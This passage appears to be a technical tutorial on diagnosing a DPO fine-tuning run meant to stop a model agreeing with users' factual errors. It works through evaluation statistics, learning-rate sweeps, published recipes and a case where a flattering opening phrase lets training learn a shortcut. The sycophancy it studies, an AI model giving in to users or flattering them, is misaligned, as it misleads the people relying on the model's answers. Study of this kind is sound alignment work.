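Both models answered the same prompts, so counting the answers that changed narrows this range without further evaluation. The standard error of the difference is 1 point if three answers improved and one got worse, but 3.2 points if 22 improved and 20 got worse.

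The developer adds 800 prompts about other facts. On all 1,000 prompts, agreement falls from 41.2% to 40.3%, as 31 answers improve and 22 get worse. The 95% interval for the change now runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.5, so a larger test wouldn't change the conclusion about this run.

The test also needs prompts where the user is right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues used DPO to train four models to keep a correct answer when a user questions it without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving up correct answers by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the model's rate of correcting its own wrong answers after seeing evidence, by 53.7 points.

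The 2,000 pairs in this case carry the same risk. The user is wrong in every pair, so a model could satisfy all of them by always contradicting the user. The developer therefore adds 300 prompts in which the user is correct, and finds that the untrained model agrees with the user on 93% of them.

### Reading the log and fitting 50 pairs

Over the last ten steps, the loss averages 0.686 and reward accuracy is 64%. The chosen reward is 0.015 above the rejected one, which means a relative gain of 0.15 nats. Held-out pairs give similar figures. The model has started to favor the chosen answers but has barely changed.

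This pattern favours more steps or a higher learning rate. It gives no reason to add pairs, because the model hasn't yet fitted the ones it has. A loss stuck at exactly 0.693 would have suggested a fault in the code, and an accuracy near 99% after a few steps would have suggested that the model had learned a shortcut.

Next, the developer trains a copy of the model on 50 of the real pairs for 40 epochs. The model sees 2,000 pairs in total, counting repeats, so the test takes no more compute than the original run. The loss falls to 0.03, and the model agrees with the error on 3 of the 50 prompts instead of 21. The software works, and the pairs can change the behaviour, at least on prompts the model has seen.

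If the loss had stayed near 0.693 or the answers had not changed, the developer would have had to look for a fault in the code or the pairs before running any sweep.

### What published small runs used

Published recipes for small datasets, several of them from work on sycophancy or character, can suggest a range of learning rates. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) used DPO to reduce sycophancy by 93% in Mistral 7B and 46% in Gemma 2 2B. A control run used the same prompts and number of updates but shuffled the labels, to separate the effect of the preference from the effect of further training.

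Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three models personas such as "sarcastic" or "loving". A larger model, instructed to play the persona, wrote all the chosen answers, and the model in training wrote all the rejected ones without that instruction. Using a different model for each side is less of a problem there than in the present case, because style is part of what the training is meant to teach. The training also included an SFT term and a KL penalty, so the results don't come from DPO alone.

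In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model separately on each of seven small datasets. On average, a judge preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 71% of comparisons. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used the same batch size, β and number of epochs as the fictional developer, but chose its learning rate with a sweep on 500 held-out examples.

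All the published runs in the table trained LoRA adapters. A dash marks a figure missing from the comparison.

| Run | Pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Peak rate | β | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional case, all weights | 2,000 | 1 | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 31 |
| Krishnan and colleagues, seven tasks | 900–1,000 | 3 | 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 169–188 |
| Ma and colleagues, resisting pressure | 233–1,006 | 3 | – | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 or 0.3 | – |
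| Pandey, sycophancy | – | 2 | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | – |
| Maiya and colleagues, character | about 6 million tokens | – | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, conflicting values | about 1,000 | 10 | 16 or 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | – | about 310 or 625 |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* | – | 1 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | – |

As a rule, adapters need about ten times the learning rate of full training, so the fictional run's rate corresponds to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an adapter. Krishnan and colleagues used that rate but took about six times as many steps as the fictional run. The other runs used rates at least ten times higher.

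Results from two studies also suggest that 2,000 pairs can be enough. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on only 336 pairs, three times each, for about 1,000 presentations, half as many as in the fictional run. The rate at which the model gave up correct answers fell by 26 to 42 points on four datasets. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on about 1,000 examples of opposing values, and the share of multiple-choice answers that matched the requested value rose from 52% to 87%.

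More pairs didn't guarantee a better result. Qwen3 8B had the largest of Ma and colleagues' training sets for resisting pressure, with 1,006 pairs, but it was the only model that gave in more often on all four datasets after preference training, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. It had given in least often before training. SFT on the same chosen answers made it give in less often on three of the four datasets, so the chosen answers alone probably don't explain the failure.

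A published success can also look inconclusive on a small test. One of Krishnan and colleagues' datasets trains a model to resist confident misconceptions, which is close to the aim here. The judge preferred the DPO model in 61% of comparisons, but with 44 test prompts the 95% interval ran from 47% to 74%.

Copying a whole recipe would still be a mistake. The 100-step warm-up in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation*, for example, is three times as long as the entire fictional run.

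### Sweeping the learning rate

The developer keeps the pairs, their order and the batch size the same, and quadruples the learning rate with each run. At the highest rate, the learning-rate budget is close to that of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, so at least one run in the sweep will probably train the model too strongly.

| Peak rate | Held-out reward accuracy | Relative gain | Agrees with errors | Agrees with correct users |
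|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64% | 0.15 nats | 40% | 93% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 74% | 1.1 nats | 36% | 93% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 83% | 7 nats | 24% | 91% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 79% | 31 nats | 15% | 68% |

The original rate was too low. At the highest rate, the model agrees with users' errors least often, but it has partly learned to contradict users whether or not they are right. Without the prompts in which the user is correct, the developer would have chosen this model, the worst in the sweep.

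The run at 8 × 10⁻⁶ is the best so far. The sweep was justified because the gain was small and accuracy was above chance, but held-out accuracy fell at the highest rate, which is a reason not to go higher. If the gain had grown from 0.15 to 31 nats while agreement with errors stayed at 40%, neither a higher rate nor more epochs would have been worth trying.

### Separating new information from more training

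Suppose the developer wants the model to agree with errors less than 20% of the time. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, held-out accuracy was still rising near the end of the epoch, which is a reason to train for longer. If only training accuracy had been rising, more epochs would probably not have helped.

After 40 epochs of SFT on their smallest dataset, which had 2,830 examples, Feng and Yang measured a loss of 0.033 on the training data and 0.770 on new examples. Each example had two possible labels, so giving each label a 50% probability would have produced a lower loss on the new examples, 0.693.

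A longer run could repeat the 2,000 pairs or add new ones. The following comparison separates the value of new pairs from the value of more training:

| Run | Pairs | Epochs | Peak rate | Steps | Learning-rate budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rate | 2,000 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 31 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Repeated pairs | 2,000 | 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 125 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |
| New pairs | 8,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 125 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ |

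The sweep already includes the higher-rate run and the baseline, which trains on 2,000 pairs for one epoch at 2 × 10⁻⁶. The two longer runs have matching learning rates at every step, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the pairs.

The higher-rate run is harder to compare with the others because, when gradients are noisy, it can move the weights up to twice as far on the same budget. The developer should therefore compare the runs' relative gain and KL divergence as well as their behaviour.

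The developer should also compare finished runs rather than checkpoints within a run, because the learning rate changes during training. With warm-up over the first 10% of steps and linear decay after that, the last of four epochs contributes only 7% of the learning rate summed over all steps.

Agreement rates also vary with the random seed. Suppose that changing only the seed gives a standard deviation of 2 points. With three seeds per run, two averages must differ by about 4.5 points to be statistically distinguishable at the 5% level, and with five seeds, by about 3 points. In the table below, "ties" means a difference too small to be distinguishable at that level, and "best" means the largest fall in agreement with errors without harm on the other prompts.

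| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No run beats the baseline | Neither training nor data of this kind is the limit | Inspect the pairs |
| All three tie and beat the baseline | The model needed more optimisation | Keep the higher rate |
| New pairs are best | The extra pairs contain useful information | Use all 8,000 |
| New pairs and repeated pairs tie, higher rate is worse | Many small steps work better than a few large ones | Train longer on the 2,000 |
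| Higher rate is best, the other two tie | The higher rate moved the model further | Raise the rate in the longer runs |
| Higher rate is best, new pairs come second | New pairs help, but the longer runs moved too little | Use all 8,000 at a higher rate |
| Higher rate and new pairs tie, repeated pairs are worse | Repetition caused overfitting | Keep the higher rate and one epoch |
| Repeated pairs beat new pairs | The new pairs are worse, or the test resembles the old ones | Read 50 new pairs and test on other facts |

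A run with shuffled labels, like Pandey's, is a useful addition. If it also lowers agreement with errors by 5 points, then 5 points of the improvement may be unrelated to the preference.

### Deciding whether to buy pairs

The full comparison needs 6,000 new pairs, which the developer hopes to avoid producing. Castricato and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU hours to produce 162,000 conversations. At that rate, 6,000 would take roughly 74 hours. Prototyping took another 20,000 to 30,000 hours, so getting the pairs right may take most of the compute.

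A smaller version of the comparison uses only existing data. The developer trains on 500 random pairs for four epochs and on all 2,000 for one epoch, both for 31 steps at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. Averaged over three seeds, agreement with errors is 27% with 500 pairs and 24% with 2,000. The 3-point difference could be chance. Even if it is real, the square-root rule suggests that another fourfold increase in pairs would reduce agreement with errors by only half as much, or 1.5 points.

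The developer therefore uses the existing 2,000 pairs again instead of buying more of the same kind. The next run lasts two epochs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the developer saves several checkpoints and tests on both groups of prompts. The results would have supported buying more pairs if the 2,000 had shown a clear advantage and training accuracy had been well above held-out accuracy.

Before paying for any pairs, the developer should also try a system prompt that tells the model to correct factual errors politely. Krishnan and colleagues had AI models turn 20 preference pairs into written instructions for an untrained model. In 75% of comparisons, a judge preferred the instructed model's answers to those of a DPO model trained on 900 to 1,000 pairs.

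That margin may be too favourable to prompting. Krishnan and colleagues used a single DPO recipe, kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, and chose the best instruction-writing model for each dataset after seeing the results. In checks on four datasets, their judge agreed with known labels on only 60% to 75% of pairs. On a broad set of ordinary requests, the instructions barely beat the untrained model (55%), while DPO did better (70%). Still, it is easy to write an instruction telling a model not to agree with factual errors, so the test is worth an hour.

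### When a flattering opening explains the labels

The same fall from 40% to 39% could come with a very different log. Reward accuracy might reach 99% by the eighth step on both training and held-out pairs. The loss might end at 0.45, which corresponds to a relative gain of about 5.6 nats, while the model's answers to the test prompts look the same as before.

The developer finds the cause by comparing the first few words of each answer. The flattering model opened 1,970 of its 2,000 answers with "What a great point!", while only 10 of the chosen answers start that way. A classifier that checks only for this phrase is right 99% of the time. When the developer removes the phrase from the held-out answers and recomputes the rewards, reward accuracy drops to 56%.

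The model being trained used this opening in only 2% of its answers before DPO. If all 5.6 nats come from making the opening less likely, its odds have fallen by a factor of about 270, and it now appears in fewer than one answer in 10,000. Training almost eliminated an opening the model rarely used, but didn't change how often the model agrees with factual errors.

A higher learning rate, more epochs or more data would now make the problem worse. A higher rate or more epochs would make the opening even less likely and leave the rest of each answer with even less influence on training. Another 6,000 pairs from the same generators would add about 5,900 more copies of the phrase. The model might also start avoiding friendly openings in general, even when the user has made a good point.

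Deleting the phrase is a quick fix, but a model told to flatter probably leaves other signs, such as exclamation marks or closing praise. The developer should repeat the audit after each deletion. If a simple classifier can still separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones by style, the developer should replace the rejected answers.

The model's own answers are a good source of preference pairs, because it agrees with the error 40% of the time. The developer samples eight answers to each prompt and checks them against the known fact. An answer that corrects the error becomes the chosen answer, and one that agrees with it becomes the rejected answer. If half the prompts produce both kinds of answer, 4,000 prompts yield 2,000 pairs. Ma and colleagues also built their pairs from each model's own behaviour before training.

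When the model always agrees with the user on a prompt, another model can rewrite the answer to correct the error. Castricato and colleagues discarded revised pairs if the original lacked the fault or the revision still contained it, and the same filter works here. The rewriting model should itself rarely give in to users, because Blank and colleagues found that DPO can pass on the tendency to give in even through neutral text.

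The new dataset also needs prompts where the user is right and the chosen answer agrees. When Ma and colleagues added 875 pairs that rewarded updating on evidence, Llama 3.1 8B kept most of its improvement on the fact-checking dataset. It gave up correct answers 26.4 points less often than before training, and no longer became worse at using evidence. But they still counted a trade-off in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

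After rebuilding the pairs, the developer should repeat the learning-rate sweep, because the old results reflect how quickly the model learned the opening.

### Decision table

The moves are in rough order of cost. "Gain" is the relative gain of the chosen answers on held-out pairs.

| Move | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the test | The interval includes a useful effect, or the gain is several nats and the score is flat | The loss is exactly 0.693 throughout, or the interval excludes any useful effect |
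| Fit 50 pairs | The loss ends close to 0.693 | Held-out accuracy and the behaviour have both clearly changed |
| Raise the learning rate | Accuracy is above chance and the gain is small | The loss jumps, held-out accuracy falls or unrelated behaviour gets worse |
| Add epochs | Held-out accuracy and the behaviour are still improving at the end | Only training accuracy is still rising |
| Add similar pairs | Training accuracy is well above held-out accuracy, and more distinct pairs help at equal steps | The model hasn't fitted the existing pairs, or accuracy is near 99% on both sets and the behaviour is unchanged |
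| Rebuild the pairs | Accuracy nears 99% within a few steps, new answers are unchanged and a surface feature predicts the labels | Accuracy stays high on pairs without that feature, and the behaviour improves |
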